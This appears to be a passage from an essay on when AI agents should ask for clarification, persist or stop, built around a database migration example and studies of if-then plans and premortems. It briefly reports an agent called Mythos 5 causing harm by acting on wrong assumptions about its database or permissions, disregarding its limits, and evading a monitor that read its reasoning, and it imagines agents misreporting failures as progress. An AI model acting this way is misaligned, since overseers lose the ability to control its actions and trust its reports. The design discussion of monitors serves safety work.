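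The agents' success rate rose from 63.6% to 74.3% on simulated household tasks and from 29.3% to 42.9% on simulated shopping. Keeping the notes without the extra reflection added only about two points on each. The paper reports that the method fixed 14.3% of the original agent's failures on the household tasks and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. Those figures match the overall gain of 10.7 points only if both are percentages of all tasks.

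Reflection often raised the agents' confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because successful runs started with high confidence, which had less room to rise. But sometimes an agent reflected on a hopeless plan and convinced itself that the plan would work. If the agent's own confidence also determines when it stops, every round of reflection could keep it working on a bad plan for longer. A developer could avoid this by letting reflection change the agent's next action, but using a separate estimator to determine whether the job should continue.

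An agent also can't work out what the company wants just by thinking more. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between acting, checking the facts and asking the user. It generates several readings of the user's goal and predicts the next action under each. If different readings lead to different actions, it asks the user. If the readings mostly agree but the action is still uncertain, it looks for more evidence.

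In our migration, "move the orders" could mean deleting the old tables or keeping them. The agent should ask which, because only one reading involves a deletion. It has to convert the dates either way, so if it can't tell whether 03/04 means March or April, it should look at other rows.

In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, 89% of the missing information was about the world and 11% was about the user. The system raised an agent's average success rate from 17.4% to 28.2% and cut its average number of steps from 28.9 to 21.3. A version that could only ask reached 25.2%, and one that could only check reached 22.9%. The full system beat the ask-only version by about five of the 165 tasks, so the evidence that it is better than asking alone is weaker than the evidence that doing something about uncertainty helps. Stronger models also benefited.

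A rule for when an agent should ask for clarification can be very simple. The instructions in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* tell the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how incomplete the request is, and to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid result. The agent rates its confidence in its action separately, and it must ask if the incompleteness rating reaches a set threshold, even when that confidence is high.

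*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that a question about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a task, while questions about inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Our agent should therefore ask on Friday what counts as a finished migration, but it can wait until Saturday to ask what to do about orders with no date.

### Deciding in advance when to give up

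People are more likely to abandon a failing approach if they plan how they will respond to bad news. In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (2007), Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen gave 183 people in Hamburg a general knowledge test. Each person chose one of three strategies, such as seeing one question per screen or seeing three, and wrote down why it was the best. The researchers included the written defense because defending a choice makes people reluctant to drop it.

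Before the test, all but one group told themselves that they would work only with the best strategy. Some of them added an if-then plan: "If I receive disappointing feedback, then I'll switch my strategy!" Others planned to respond to disappointing feedback by thinking about how well the strategy had been working.

Halfway through, people began to see either improving or worsening scores. They then received a disappointing report on the first half and could change strategy. The table shows how many did.

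| Preparation | Recent scores getting worse | Recent scores improving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Plan to think it over | 70% | 35% |

The goal alone had almost no effect. The plan to switch worked regardless of how people were doing, while people who had planned to think it over switched mainly when their scores were getting worse. Each group had only about 23 people, so the percentages are rough.

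In a second study, 48 people imagined commuting to a new job and being late more and more often. When they had only a few seconds to decide, those with a plan to switch became more likely to say they would change how they travelled, while those with a plan to think it over did not. A reviewing rule may therefore work only if time is set aside for the review.

The finding most relevant to AI agents is that, in a pilot study, people with a plan to switch changed strategy more often than others, although they were no more dissatisfied with their current one. The plan seems to have changed their behavior but not their opinion of the strategy. The experiments don't show that switching was the right choice because, unknown to the participants, the strategies had no effect on the scores.

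If-then plans are better known for helping people persist than for helping them stop. According to the review *You have to let go sometimes*, people who used them more in everyday life gave up on goals less. For a plan to help with stopping, it has to include the conditions for giving up.

Some evidence suggests that agents also need an explicit way to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that explicitly letting agents quit made them substantially safer and hardly less helpful. Most agents had a "compulsion to act" that only specific instructions overcame. Chen and colleagues similarly found that stuck agents stopped much sooner when they had a tool for handing over the problem.

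### Imagining failure in advance

Anyone writing such a plan has to guess what might go wrong. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. Jason Collins reviews the evidence in *The premortem* and calls it thin. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had already happened. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good, but supporters of premortems often cite the experiment as showing that people identify the right reasons 30% more often.

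Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students evaluate a plan for a flu lockdown. Premortems lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) provide better evidence that premortems help. They asked 101 programme managers and engineers to find risks in a plan, based on a real project, to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a premortem found more risks that independent judges rated as both creative and plausible, and more of the serious problems that people on the real project had missed.

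Imagining how a task could fail is useful because it produces a list of risks. An agent can check those risks, but it shouldn't lower its estimate of success just because it has imagined failing.

*PreFlect* (2026) describes a counterpart for AI agents. It compares an agent's successes and failures across three attempts at each task to find recurring planning mistakes. Before starting a new task, the agent checks its plan against those mistakes and revises it.

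Going through a plan one step at a time also seems to help. In *SIMMER* (2026), six models wrote plans for tasks such as preparing a meal, and all of them made fewer mistakes when they predicted each step's consequences before including it. A general instruction to criticise and improve the whole plan cut failures by more than 40% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but did little for weaker models or made their plans worse.

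### A stopping rule for the migration

On Friday, the agent and the company could agree on this rule, using the thresholds from earlier examples:

1. Work on the scratch copy until 8 p.m. on Saturday or for 600 commands, whichever ends first. If the tests haven't passed by then, leave the site on MySQL and report.
2. Count a fix as failed if the new database still rejects any row that the fix should have repaired. After two failed fixes, drop the approach and ask a separate estimator to review the job. Stop if its estimate is below 30%, or after dropping three approaches.
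3. Pause if any premise in the table below is false, or if the agent can't confirm it.
4. Begin Sunday's switch only if the tests have passed and the separate estimator puts the chance of success above 75%. Once half the orders have moved, finish if the chance is above 25%, and otherwise move them back.
5. Delete the old tables only after an explicit yes from the company, however likely the deletion is to work.

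| Premise | How to check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The address leads to the scratch copy | Ask the server for its name | Before every command that deletes or overwrites data |
| The new system can store all the shop's data | Load one row of each kind | Before converting the tables |
| The backup works | Restore it on a spare server and run the tests | Before the switch |
| The company still wants the switch | Read any new messages | Before the switch |

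Suppose the agent's first two fixes on Saturday assume that the rejected dates are in American format. Both fail, so the agent drops that approach. The estimator receives the rejected rows and the error log, but not the agent's explanations. It finds 400 orders with no date at all and puts the migration's chance of success at 45%. The agent would have turned the job down at 45% on Friday, but under the rule it continues. It asks the company which date to use and converts other tables while it waits. The company chooses the payment date, the tests pass, and the estimate rises to 82%, so the switch goes ahead.

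The limit of two fixes comes from the earlier stopping calculation, so it should change with the resources each try uses. A preset limit still works when the agent's credence is wrong.

However, a count of failures doesn't show whether things are getting better, and people with a plan to switch ignored improvement too. Two failures therefore lead to a review, while the deadline ends the work regardless of the review's outcome. The agent also needs a definition of a failed fix, because without one it could describe its fifth failure as partial progress.

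The software that runs the agent should keep the count and enforce the deadline. Within a few turns of a reminder about its limits, Mythos 5 was much less likely to obey it, so a rule the agent read on Friday may have little effect by Saturday night. The agent can ask the company for more time, but it shouldn't be able to extend the deadline itself.

### An optimistic executor with a realistic monitor

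The design closest to the human pattern would split the work between two programs. An executor would write fixes using an estimate that the migration has an 80% chance of success, while a monitor would track the 50% chance that the evidence supports. A developer might want this if higher estimates of success turned out to make language models try harder.

To be safe, the design would have to meet several conditions:

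- The monitor's estimate has to decide when to stop and whether to begin the switch, and it has to be the one the company sees. Otherwise the executor will start a switch that loses money on average.
- The executor may be optimistic only about whether it can make the work succeed. Optimism about which database it is connected to, or what it has permission to do, could cause the kind of harm that Mythos 5 did.
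- The monitor should see the executor's commands and their results, but not its reasoning, which made Anthropic's monitor far less likely to flag Mythos 5's actions.
- The monitor needs to run checks of its own. An optimistic executor may never open the error log, and a monitor that only reads the executor's record won't see the log either.
- The monitor has to be able to halt the executor, for example by withdrawing its database login.

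Nobody seems to have tested this combination. Zhang and colleagues used a single agent's confidence to trigger reflection. Khullar and colleagues compared ways of reviewing work but didn't try to make the agent that produced it more optimistic.

A fair test would compare the optimistic executor with one that has an accurate estimate and an instruction to keep going until the monitor stops it. Both would have the same monitor and budget. The researcher would count wasted attempts and harmful actions as well as completed jobs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55%, the researcher would need roughly 1,600 attempts with each version.

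Training a model to be an optimistic executor could also make the monitor optimistic if the developer uses the same model for both jobs. Giving the executor a false estimate in its instructions would avoid this, but a capable model might notice that the evidence doesn't support the estimate. An instruction to persist has neither problem, so an optimistic executor would be worth building only if it completed noticeably more jobs than one told to persist.
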